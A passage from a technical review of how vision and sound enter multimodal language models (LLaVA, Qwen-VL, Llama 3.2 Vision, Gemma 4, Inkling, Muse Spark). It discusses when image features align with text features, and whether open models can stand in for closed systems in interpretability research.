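Training has two stages. An and colleagues describe a pretraining stage that updates only the projector, leaving the language model and encoder unchanged. LLaVA-1.5 used 595,000 captioned images for this stage and 665,000 instruction-following examples for the next, according to *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025). The second stage changes the language model's weights, so it is still closely related to its text-only counterpart but no longer identical.

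### The Qwen-VL line

Alibaba's Qwen-VL models have the same three parts but received far more training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four dense models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 235 billion. A small network called the merger serves as the projector. It also compresses each 2 by 2 block of image features into one token, so a 16 by 16 grid becomes 64 tokens.

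To build Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team trained the merger alone on 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and visual data. Qwen3-VL is still an adapted model because it started from the text model Qwen3, but it has had far more visual training than LLaVA. The data included about 30 million in-house images for reading text, three million PDFs from the web and four million internal documents, so researchers can use Qwen3-VL to study how a model reads documents. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL wrote many of the captions in the training data, so agreement between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models.

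**Position coding** gives the model the location of each patch. Models in this line use rotary coding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates pair $j$ by the angle $p\,\omega_j$, where $p$ is the token's position and $\omega_j$ is a frequency fixed for that pair. When attention compares a query with a key, the rotations make the result depend on the distance between them. A video patch has three positions: time, row and column. Qwen2-VL gave each position its own block of pairs. Because the frequencies run from fast to slow along the vector, each position got a different range, which hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL interleaves the three positions across the pairs, so each gets both fast and slow frequencies. It also writes the time of each group of frames into the sequence as ordinary text, which a researcher can edit directly.

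The other main change is **injection at several depths**. Earlier Qwen-VL models passed only the encoder's final output to the language model. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the residual stream at the image positions in the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. This adds three terms to the residual-stream sum, so the starting vector no longer contains everything the encoder supplied. An experiment that patches a vector in layer 2 may therefore replace a mixture of the language model's own computation and newly added encoder output.

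Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested how much these injections matter. They made 128 pairs of images that differed only in whether one object was red or blue, then sent one version to the normal input and the other to the deeper layers. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, changing the image at the normal input changed 65–74% of answers about the object's colour, while changing it at the deeper layers changed none.

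The deeper features can still help when the normal input is poor. In one synthetic task, blurring the image everywhere lowered both models' scores by 50 percentage points. Supplying sharp features through the deeper layers alone recovered 48 points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. Although the two models share a design and a developer, a finding about how one uses the injected features still needs to be tested on the other.

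A closed system could use something like DeepStack without its users being able to tell. In a comparison in *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), adding DeepStack to a different model sped up training but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results.

### Where Qwen3.5 and Qwen4 belong

Qwen3.5 (February 2026) probably belongs among the jointly pretrained models. Its model card credits "early fusion training on multimodal tokens" for its visual abilities, and Alibaba calls it "natively multimodal" without defining the term. The trillions of vision-language tokens that Alibaba reports in the training data don't by themselves distinguish it from Qwen3-VL, which was trained on a similar scale. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a report on search models built from Qwen3.5, says more plainly that Qwen3.5 was trained on interleaved text, images and video rather than built by extending a text-only model.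 None of these descriptions rules out an initial phase of training on text alone.

The architecture has changed less than the training. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a visual front end similar to Qwen3-VL's, with an encoder and merger but without DeepStack. The language model differs more, since only eight of the 32 layers in the 9B version use ordinary attention, and the other 24 compress earlier tokens into a running summary. Attention knockout can't simply block one word's access to one image patch in those 24 layers, so methods that work on Qwen3-VL need changes before they work on this model.

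Qwen4 is harder to classify as native or adapted. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported in November 2026 that the flagship, Qwen4-Max, has "native" vision. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and that Alibaba is keeping its weights closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. On 4 December, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts text, images and video. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) gives its size as 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, but doesn't describe its training route. Qwen3-VL is therefore the newest Qwen model that clearly counts as adapted. Qwen4-Max and Qwen4-35B-A3B could make a useful pair for testing stand-ins if they turn out to share a training route.

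### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta kept language and vision further apart in Llama 3.2 Vision, released in 2024. It added cross-attention layers to Llama 3.1, an already trained text model. Meta trained these layers and the image encoder but left the language model's own parameters unchanged to preserve its text abilities.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains why Meta added vision to an already trained language model. Separate teams could work on vision and language in parallel, and Meta could avoid the difficulties of joint pretraining, including competition between the modalities. The approach also saved computation because full-resolution images didn't have to pass through every layer of the language model.

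The layers added for vision hold roughly 17 billion of the 87.7 billion parameters in the language part of the 90B model. In *Extracting language model only*, Hugging Face user mariboo counted the 87.7 billion and asked why there weren't about 70 billion. A reply explained that the language part contains 20 cross-attention layers as well as the 80 text layers, and that discarding the cross-attention layers leaves the expected number.

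At a word position $t$, the residual stream becomes

$$h_t^{(L)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{l}\left(a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}\right) + \sum_{k} c_t^{(k)}$$

where $c_t^{(k)}$ is what cross-attention layer $k$ adds. Without an image, the model skips these layers, every $c_t^{(k)}$ is zero, and what remains is the text model. With an image, everything it contributes has to enter through these terms.

Llama 3.2 Vision keeps the language model weights of Llama 3.1 unchanged, which makes it a clean test of added vision. If researchers have found the components of Llama 3.1 that retrieve facts about dogs from the word "dog", they can check whether a photograph of a dog activates the same components in Llama 3.2 Vision. In LLaVA or Qwen3-VL, a difference between picture and word could also come from changes to the language model during visual training.

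For the same reason, the model is a poor test of joint training. Training on images never changed the weights in its text layers. If a component in those layers responds to both the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog, the added layers must have learned to produce a signal that the component already responded to. This can't show whether a network trained on text and images from the start would develop such a component.

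### Tools from text research

A language model with vision added can reuse interpretability tools built for the original language model, as well as its weights. One such tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the model's output matrix to see which words the vector most resembles. It is quick but tends to fail in early layers, where vectors aren't yet in a form the output matrix can decode. Sparse autoencoders can work at any layer but take a lot of compute to train, so it helps that Google has published a set called Gemma Scope for its text model Gemma 2.

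Researchers have also begun to trace whole mechanisms in adapted models. *Counting Circuits* (2026) examines how LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL count objects. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) searches five models from three families for the point where written words in a picture enter the language computation. These include the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, which researchers can compare layer by layer because both have 36 layers. But the 4B version also has a smaller image encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model's size.

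### When image vectors start to resemble text

Venhoff and colleagues used Gemma Scope to find out where in a language model visual information takes a form that text features can describe. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and trained only a linear projector between them, on LLaVA-1.5's data. Since the language model never changed, its text autoencoders still applied. (The fit wasn't perfect, because Google had trained the autoencoders on the base model and the team used the instruction-tuned version.)

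For each layer $l$, they measured how badly the autoencoder rebuilt the $N$ image vectors:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert v_l^i - \mathrm{SAE}_l(v_l^i)\right\rVert^2$$

A high error means that text features describe the image vectors poorly. The other two measures were the number of active features and whether GPT-4o judged that the description of any of the three strongest matched something in the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that layer, the model was processing image vectors that its text features described poorly.

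Freezing the language model makes this result easy to interpret but also limits it. A single linear map had to do all the adapting, and the model was weak. It scored 39.6% on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Venhoff and colleagues leave open whether a model trained end to end would align its features earlier.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, offer an explanation for late alignment. They argue that the encoder gives image vectors most of their meaning before they enter the language model, while word vectors acquire theirs layer by layer. In PaliGemma-3B, an adapted model with 18 layers, an image patch's nearest neighbours were visually related patches even before the first layer. If they are right, an image vector could be meaningful and still not match early text features, because it resembles the vectors that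 text produces only in later layers.

Their main evidence is that image vectors barely change between layers. They overwrote the vectors in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4, then measured the shift in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.20 for image vectors and 34.23 for text vectors.

Much of this large contrast is built into the experiment. The text positions include the one from which the model predicts its next word, so replacing that vector late in the network discards most of the computation behind the prediction. The image positions affect the output only if text positions still attend to them. A small effect from replacing the image vectors could therefore mean that they hadn't changed, or that they had but the model was hardly using them by then.

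Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language*, give reason to take the second possibility seriously. In seven adapted models, they set the image vectors to zero at one layer at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this in early layers but changed little when they did it beyond layers 18–20, except at one late layer in LLaVA and some similar models.

Shanbhag and colleagues also found that each layer's image vectors closely resembled those of the layer before. But small changes can add up over 18 layers, so this doesn't show that the last vectors resemble the first. The results also varied by model, and in the larger PaliGemma2-10B the early layers substantially changed the image vectors. The researchers tested only 100–200 samples, and note that they did not retrain any model to check whether its design caused the pattern.

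### Recognised too late to recall

Late alignment matters if it changes what a model can do. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions such as which country the glacier in a photograph is in. A model has to identify the glacier as Perito Moreno and then recall that it is in Argentina. In text models, early MLP layers retrieve such facts at the token positions of the name. If a model identifies the glacier only in its middle layers, the early layers have already run without that information.

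The team asked 14 models 1,000 questions each, counting only pictures whose subject the model could name. They compared the answers with those of the original text model, which received the subject's name as text. The table shows ten of the models. "Native" here means trained end to end with multimodal data from the start, and native models have no separate text model listed.

| Model | Type, according to Venhoff and colleagues | Correct from text | Correct from image | Relative change |
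|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | adapter | 41% | 23% | −43.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | adapter | 30% | 19% | −36.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | adapter | 44% | 28% | −36.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | cross-attention | 36% | 31% | −13.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | adapter | 41% | 36% | −12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapter | 30% | 28% | −6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | adapter | 49% | 53% | +8.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | native | 40% | 40% | 0.0% |
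| Gemini 2.0 Flash | native | 66% | 63% | −4.5% |
| GPT-4o | native | 77% | 73% | −5.2% |

To find the cause, they compared where five of the open models and their text counterparts retrieved facts. They added noise to the name or the image, then used gradients to estimate how much each layer's attention and MLP contributed to restoring the original answer. The text models relied on early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the last position. For images, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both early and middle-to-late layers, but the three LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late ones.

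The team used activation patching to test whether the missing early step mattered. For questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its text counterpart got right, they copied the text model's early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA model. This recovered 35% of the accuracy gap on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random. Their method had an advantage over the random baseline because it used the position that most favoured the text model's answer. The result supports their explanation but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

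They also trained probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed, using the vectors at the question's word positions. The probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Because the probes read only word positions, they measured when the object's identity reached the question. That information may have been present at the image positions in earlier layers.

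Asking the models to reason in writing before answering often helped. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% and LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, though LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one percentage point. The gains fit the explanation, since a model that has written "Perito Moreno" can process the name from its first layer.

### Is late alignment an artefact?

A critic could object that these findings describe a side effect of adding vision to a model already trained on text. The model's early layers learned to process words, and a projector then put image features in some of the positions where words would go. A network trained on pictures and words together might recognize images without this delay. If so, a late-recognition mechanism found in LLaVA would not be evidence about a jointly pretrained closed system.

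The objection is persuasive for LLaVA, but Qwen2.5-VL shows that it doesn't apply to every adapted model. Qwen2.5-VL also began as a text model, yet it recognised objects early and used the same two places for recall as its text-only counterpart. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that its multimodal training, on more than 4 trillion tokens, explains the difference. This is plausible but untested, because Qwen2.5-VL also differs from LLaVA in its encoder, data and starting model.

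When Song and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL answer from intermediate layers, its accuracy stayed near zero until layer 18. This is compatible with early recognition, since identifying a dog and producing an answer about it are different steps. "Late alignment" can refer to either step, so anyone claiming that a closed system shares it needs to specify which.

On fact recall, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved more like Qwen2.5-VL than like LLaVA, losing about 5% of their accuracy when given a picture. This supports using heavily trained adapted models as stand-ins for this task, though similar scores don't show that the models work the same way. The result is weaker evidence for joint training than the table's labels suggest, because OpenAI hasn't said when GPT-4o's training began to include images, and Venhoff and colleagues partly assumed that the model is "native".

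To separate the effect of training order from that of training volume, researchers would need to train two models with the same architecture, data and total amount of training, only one of which learned text first. None of these studies trained such a pair. Until someone does, researchers who find a mechanism in LLaVA can at least check whether it also appears in Qwen2.5-VL or Qwen3-VL before attributing it to a closed system.

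## The case for recent models pretrained on several modalities together

Several open-weight models released since 2025 may combine joint training with strong performance. Their developers included images, and often sound, in pretraining, and the models answer in text. Qwen3-VL also performs well, but it began as a text model. Chameleon was trained on images and text together but performs worse than current models.

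The case for using these models as stand-ins is that they match more of what Google has disclosed about Gemini 3 Pro, a sparse mixture-of-experts model that takes in text, images, audio and video and returns only text. Meta's Muse Spark Open takes the same inputs, has a similarly sparse design, and is several times larger than Qwen3-VL. The reports and studies below describe or examine the models for their own sake, and none makes this case outright.

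Behavioural evidence offers little support for preferring models pretrained on several modalities together. In Venhoff and colleagues' test of fact recall, the adapted Qwen2.5-VL lost only slightly more accuracy than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Takes in sound | Image input | Training route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion (17 billion) | no | encoder | joint, according to Meta |
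| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | no | encoder | adapted |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion (all) | no | frozen encoder | probably joint |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion (all) | yes | raw patches | from scratch |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion (12 billion) | yes | patches through a small network | text, images, audio and video; order unclear |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion (42 billion) | yes | not stated | "natively multimodal", undefined |

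An and colleagues list Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 as native models. In both, an encoder turns the image into vectors that enter a shared mixture-of-experts transformer. Llama 4 belongs in this group because Meta said at its launch that it had pretrained the model jointly on text, images and video. But Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train an earlier text model, Kimi K2, on mixed text and images, so it is an adapted model, though one of the largest that researchers can download.

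### Gemma 4 12B and its siblings

Google's Gemma 4 family is useful because it includes similar models with and without encoders from one developer. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes five models and calls them all "natively multimodal". Four have encoders, whose weights Google kept frozen during pretraining. Google trained the fifth, Gemma 4 12B, from scratch, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, June 2026) describes it as a "unified, encoder-free" model.

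Suppose the dog photograph goes into Gemma 4 12B with a limit of 280 image tokens. If the model follows the same resizing rule as its siblings, the software first enlarges the photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 768 by 768. It then cuts the result into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 48 by 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch contains 6,912 numbers. A single matrix $W$ turns them into a vector of the length the transformer uses, 3,840:

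$$h_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(W x_i + p_{r,c}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ holds the pixel values, $p_{r,c}$ encodes the patch's row and column, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The projection has 35 million parameters and does the job of the 550-million-parameter encoder in the two largest siblings. ($W$ alone would have about 26.5 million, so the figure presumably includes the position vectors.)

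This step loses some information. The projection maps 6,912 numbers to 3,840, so there are at least 3,072 independent ways to change a patch without changing its vector. Training determines which differences are lost. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so most of the loss can fall on fine texture, but that includes the detail that makes up small print.

Sound needs even less preparation. The software splits the waveform, sampled 16,000 times a second, into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each. A projection maps each chunk directly to one input token for the transformer, so a second of speech becomes 25 tokens. In the two smallest models in the family, E2B and E4B, a 305-million-parameter encoder processes a spectrogram first. The encoder's output is also continuous, so neither design uses discrete audio tokens.

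The Gemma 4 models with image encoders start from smaller patches, 16 by 16 pixels. After the encoder processes them, the software merges each 3 by 3 group into one token. A token therefore covers 48 by 48 pixels in every Gemma 4 model, but only the models with encoders process the smaller patches first. The table shows scores on InfographicVQA, a test of questions about text-heavy graphics, at two limits on the number of image tokens.

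| Model | Image encoder | Sound input | Score, 1,120 tokens | Score, 280 tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 150 million | encoder | 63.9 | 44.6 | 19.3 |
| E4B | 150 million | encoder | 70.0 | 54.8 | 15.2 |
| 12B | none | raw chunks | 88.4 | 58.7 | 29.7 |
| 26B-A4B | 550 million | no | 89.3 | 77.8 | 11.5 |
| 31B | 550 million | no | 92.0 | 82.8 | 9.2 |

With a high token limit, the 12B model nearly matches the larger 26B-A4B, but with a low one it falls much further than any other model in the family. When converting documents to text, it makes fewer errors than E4B at the higher limit but more at the lower one. On MMMU Pro, which tests university-level reasoning about images, lowering the limit reduces its score by only 1.4 points. The projection likely discards small print unless the software enlarges the picture enough, while an encoder can extract the print before merging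 patches. The Gemma Team did not test this explanation. Researchers who use the 12B model to study reading should therefore set the token limit high, or they may attribute errors caused by the input stage to the model's reading mechanism.

The evidence on sound is mixed. The 12B model translates speech about as well as E4B, which has far fewer parameters. But *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites one outside test in which the 12B model got 23.9% of words wrong when transcribing GigaSpeech recordings, compared with 11.1% for E4B.

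No two models in the family differ only in whether they have an encoder. E2B and E4B are smaller than the 12B model and have extra embeddings that feed into every layer. The 31B model is more than twice the size of the 12B model and was not trained on sound.

### Inkling

Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes a similar approach at a larger scale. Harwath and colleagues describe the smaller version, Inkling-Small, which has 42 layers and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video. It cuts images into patches of 40 by 40 pixels and passes each through a four-layer network. This network is more powerful than Gemma's single matrix, but it handles one patch at a time, so the transformer has to do any comparison between patches. For sound, Inkling-Small receives the energy in each frequency band, rounded to fixed levels, instead of the raw waveform.

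Inkling-Small is a mixture-of-experts model, so it is closer than Gemma 4 12B to Gemini 3 Pro's disclosed design, but its routing makes it harder to study.

### Early layers that work like encoders

An encoder-free model still has to turn pixels into objects and sound into words. Harwath and colleagues proposed that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small do this for each modality separately, before the modalities mix.

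The first experiment tested whether the text and image accompanying a recording affect how the models represent it. It paired 1,000 speech recordings with a neutral text and a plain gradient image. Three other conditions replaced the text with a request to transcribe the speech, replaced it with a request to identify the speaker's emotion, or replaced the image with a real photograph. A fourth combined the photograph with the transcription request. An audio encoder would produce the same vectors for a recording in every condition because it receives only the sound.

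To compare the vectors, they used a similarity measure called CKA. In its linear form, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold one layer's audio vectors in the two conditions, after subtracting the average vector from each. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale.

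In Gemma 4 12B, similarity stayed well above 0.9 up to layer 12 of 48, then declined gradually. Results for images were much the same: when the team gave the model 797 photographs with no caption, the right caption or a wrong one, the image vectors barely changed before layer 12. In Inkling-Small, the audio vectors stayed nearly constant until the last layer, and captions began to affect the image vectors at layer 10, but only slightly.

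CKA can miss some effects of context. If a prompt shifted every audio vector by the same amount, CKA would still be 1, because it is computed after subtracting the average, which removes the shift. The team's next experiment avoids this weakness because it measures answers.

The experiment used OmniBench, a set of 1,142 questions designed to require both a picture and a recording. The researchers ran the text, image and sound through the model separately, with padding in place of the missing parts. At a chosen layer, they joined the three sets of vectors and let the model continue normally. If the model usually starts combining information needed for the answer across modalities before that layer, keeping them separate until then should lower accuracy.

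Joining the vectors as late as layer 12 left both models near their normal accuracy, which is 40.4% for Gemma 4 12B and 43.8% for Inkling-Small, where guessing would give 25%. Joining them later than that reduced Gemma to chance and Inkling-Small to about 37%. This is good evidence that the models don't need early mixing for these questions, but weaker evidence that they never use it, since Gemma's normal score is only 15 points above chance and a small loss would be hard to detect. Results might also differ on tasks that depend on precise timing, such as matching speech to lip movements.

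Harwath and colleagues found that the drop in Inkling-Small probably comes from its boundary tokens, which mark where one modality stops and the next starts. The model's audio and image vectors hardly respond to context. When it processed the modalities separately instead of together, the vectors for the image, sound and question stayed similar, but those at the boundary tokens changed sharply after layer 12. Inkling-Small seems to store much of its combined information at these tokens. Chameleon's end-of-image token plays a similar role, although Chameleon, unlike Inkling-Small, reads discrete image tokens.

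### What the early layers compute

The team also measured how strongly each layer's audio vectors correlated with known properties of the speech. In Gemma 4 12B, similarity to a spectrogram began very low, as expected from a raw waveform, and reached 0.95 at layer 3, so the model had in effect learned to compute a spectrogram. Similarity to individual speech sounds peaked at layer 8 and similarity to words at layer 9. From layer 10, the vectors increasingly matched the meaning of the whole sentence. Inkling-Small showed nearly the same pattern, with peaks at layers 7 and 9.

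Dedicated speech encoders such as HuBERT go through these stages in a similar order, but they retain more information about speech sounds after the peak. This is consistent with the results when the researchers used the first 12 layers of Gemma and Inkling-Small as an encoder for other tasks. Gemma's layers identified speakers with 85% accuracy, compared with 81% for the smaller HuBERT and 90% for the larger one. In transcription, Gemma's layers got 9.6% of words wrong and Inkling-Small's got 19.1% wrong, compared with 3.6% for the larger HuBERT.

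Gemma's early layers are weaker at vision than the encoder SigLIP2-base. Vectors from layer 10, the best of the first 12, averaged 58.4 across ten image tasks, compared with 73.6 for SigLIP2. On a set of cat and dog breeds, their accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 92.9%. For the dog photograph, Gemma might represent "dog" by layer 10 but the breed only later, perhaps in layers where the picture and the question already mix. A model with an encoder could identify the breed before the language model begins.

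Finally, the researchers trained small networks to imitate Gemma's first 12 layers on sound alone. A network with 200 million parameters, about 7% of the 2.73 billion in those layers, kept most of their performance. E4B's audio encoder is roughly that size, at 305 million parameters. Harwath and colleagues conclude that encoder-free models probably use parameters and training time to relearn what an existing encoder could have provided.

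### What carries over from models with encoders

The study is somewhat reassuring for researchers who have worked on LLaVA or Qwen3-VL. If models without encoders also process each modality separately before combining them, a finding about how the modalities combine may hold whether or not the closed system has an encoder. That would help with Gemini and GPT-6, whose developers haven't disclosed whether these models have one.

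Layer numbers, however, don't match across models. Layer 12 of Gemma 4 12B corresponds more closely to the output of LLaVA's encoder than to layer 12 of LLaVA's language model. A mechanism that appears a third of the way through LLaVA's language model would therefore appear more than a third of the way through Gemma 4 12B. Researchers should measure where the modalities start to mix in each model and count layers from there.

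Findings about the visual processing itself are less likely to carry over. An encoder's weights process only images, whereas the early layers of Gemma 4 12B use the same weights for pixels, sound and words. An MLP unit in those layers that responds to edges in a picture may also respond to some property of text. Harwath and colleagues showed that a separate network can imitate the audio processing, but this doesn't establish how specialized the original weights are for each modality.

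The study's main gap is that it doesn't compare Gemma 4 12B with a similar model that has encoders, such as E4B. E4B's language model receives sound that an encoder has already processed. If its modalities mix almost at once, the first 12 layers of Gemma 4 12B probably do the processing that an encoder would otherwise do. If they also stay separate for the first quarter of the language model, early separation may be a general property of these transformers and have little to do with a missing encoder. The second result is plausible because the image vectors in some adapted models match text features only in later layers. E4B's weights are public, so anyone can run this test.

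The attention pattern is another possible influence. In both Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small, only one layer in six lets a token attend across the whole sequence, and the rest restrict it to nearby tokens. Gemma's second full-attention layer is layer 12, which is also where mixing seems to begin. The experiments don't separate the effect of this layout from the effect of what the model learned.

### Muse Spark Open

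Muse Spark Open comes from the same line as Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark*, as a "natively multimodal reasoning model". Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports that it took in text, images and speech and returned text, and that Meta did not disclose its size, architecture, training data or methods.

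On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a later version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and a context of a million tokens. The announcement again uses the term "natively multimodal" without defining it and doesn't mention encoders or training data. Researchers can learn from the weights whether the model has an encoder, but not when images entered training, and that timing is the main reason to prefer a jointly pretrained model.

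Muse Spark 1.2's relationship to Meta's closed models is unusually well documented. In *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's PyTorch team explains that the model builds on the August Muse Spark release and shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3. Meta added further safety training because people who download the weights will run the model without the safeguards of its hosted service.

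For studying Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta serves it, this is a better stand-in than any other model discussed so far. The two should share nearly all of what they learned in pretraining, including how they represent a dog. The extra safety training is most likely to affect refusals and answers about sensitive pictures, but it could also change internal features that have other uses. Researchers can check for differences by sending the same pictures to the hosted and downloaded models, then covering parts of each picture to see whether both models' answers depend on the same regions. Running such a large model is expensive, which will limit how many groups can do this.

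Meta intends to keep its strongest system, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). It is unclear whether Muse Wonder was built from the same base model as Muse Spark Open or takes in images the same way.

### A stand-in from the same developer

One reason to use Muse Spark Open as a stand-in for Muse Wonder, or Gemma for Gemini, is that two models from the same company may share data filters, captioning methods and training code that the company has never described. A stand-in from another company can be chosen to match a closed system only on features that the closed system's developer has disclosed. Google and Meta don't make this argument in the documents about their open models, and it holds only to the extent that they do reuse undisclosed methods and code.

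Google's documents give some evidence of reuse between Gemini and Gemma 4. The Gemma Team took Gemma 4's tokenizer from Gemini 2.5. It based the audio encoder in E2B and E4B on the Universal Speech Model, which also supplied the audio features for the first Gemini models. Gemma 4's training data ends in January 2025, the same month as Gemini 3 Pro's. But no single Gemma 4 model has all the known similarities. Only 26B-A4B has Gemini 3 Pro's mixture-of-experts design, and it doesn't accept audio. E4B has the related audio encoder but is a small dense model. Gemma 4 12B is appealing as a clean example of joint training, but it has neither of these similarities to Gemini.

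Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's predicted probabilities, so the two tend to give similar answers even if they compute them differently. Google trained Gemma 3 this way. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* calls Gemma 4's pretraining "similar" but doesn't mention distillation. If Gemma 4 was distilled from a Gemini model, agreement between the two on a set of pictures would be weak evidence that they compute their answers the same way.

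Meta's models offer a way to measure the problem. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a dense 30-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA describes as distilled from Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that it has a two-billion-parameter image encoder and a 28-billion-parameter text decoder. It processes video without the soundtrack, so it doesn't accept every type of input that Muse Spark does. Hugging Face lists similar MMMU Pro scores for Muse Glimmer (74), Gemma 4 31B (73) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B (75), so these scores are weak evidence of Muse Glimmer's origins.

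Researchers can study both Muse Glimmer, a distilled model, and Muse Spark Open, a close relative of its teacher and possibly the teacher itself. They could locate a mechanism in Muse Glimmer, such as the layers that carry "dog" from the picture to the answer, and test whether Muse Spark Open has a counterpart. If it usually does, that would strengthen the case for using Gemma to study Gemini, though Google's methods may differ from Meta's. If it usually doesn't, a shared developer would be little reason to choose a distilled model as a stand-in.

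## The case against relying on any released model

Every open model considered so far differs from Gemini or GPT-6 in ways that nobody outside Google or OpenAI can fully list. Researchers who find that disqualifying have three alternatives. They can study open models for their own sake, and Michaelov and colleagues argue for something close to this. They can train small models built for comparison, as some teams do, though nobody in multimodal research seems to advocate it explicitly. Or they can seek access to the closed system's internals, which several safety organisations argue for.

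### Studying open models for what they are

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed systems undermine three assumptions that researchers rely on. For example, a researcher who reports that a closed system recognises dog breeds well, and explains why, assumes that the same model will remain available, that the model itself produced the answers, and that its outputs contain enough information to support the explanation.

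Developers change closed models, sometimes without announcing it. On a test of identifying prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison. Closed systems also have hidden components around the model, which is a second reason not to rely on a released model as a stand-in.

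The third problem would remain even if developers fixed the other two. In one of the paper's examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. A model that understands the situation should assign "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it ranks another word first. A researcher who has the weights can compare the two probabilities. Asking a closed system which word is better instead tests how well it answers questions about sentences.

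Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour. They also reject choosing a closed model over an open one "on the basis of reported performance alone", because the reported scores have the same problems. They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible. They respond to the objection that large models are expensive to run by saying that the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

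Researchers can't tell from open weights alone which training captions led a model to call every dog in the snow a husky. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops the open Olmo language models, described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data and tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test targeted fixes.

This is good advice for someone who wants to understand language models in general, but it is less useful to someone worried about a particular closed system, such as one that misreads road signs. Michaelov and colleagues accept studying closed models to learn how deployed systems affect people or whether a system can cause some harm, so a tester could legitimately show that the system misreads signs. They reject using that system to study the mechanism, but they don't say how to decide when a mechanism found in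 an open model explains the closed system's failure.

Its argument does suggest a modest use for stand-ins. Suppose work on an open model leads researchers to predict that a certain kind of glare will make a closed system misread signs. One confirmed misreading would prove that the failure can happen, and closed models can provide this kind of existence proof. It would also show that the prediction was useful, though the closed system might fail for a different reason than the open model.

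### Training small models that differ in one feature

Comparing released models is a poor way to find out what a design choice does. Chameleon and LLaVA, for instance, differ in at least four ways. Let $M$ be some measurement, such as the first layer at which a probe can read "dog" from the word positions. As a first approximation, the difference between models A and B is

$$M_A - M_B = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\left(x_j^A - x_j^B\right) + \varepsilon$$

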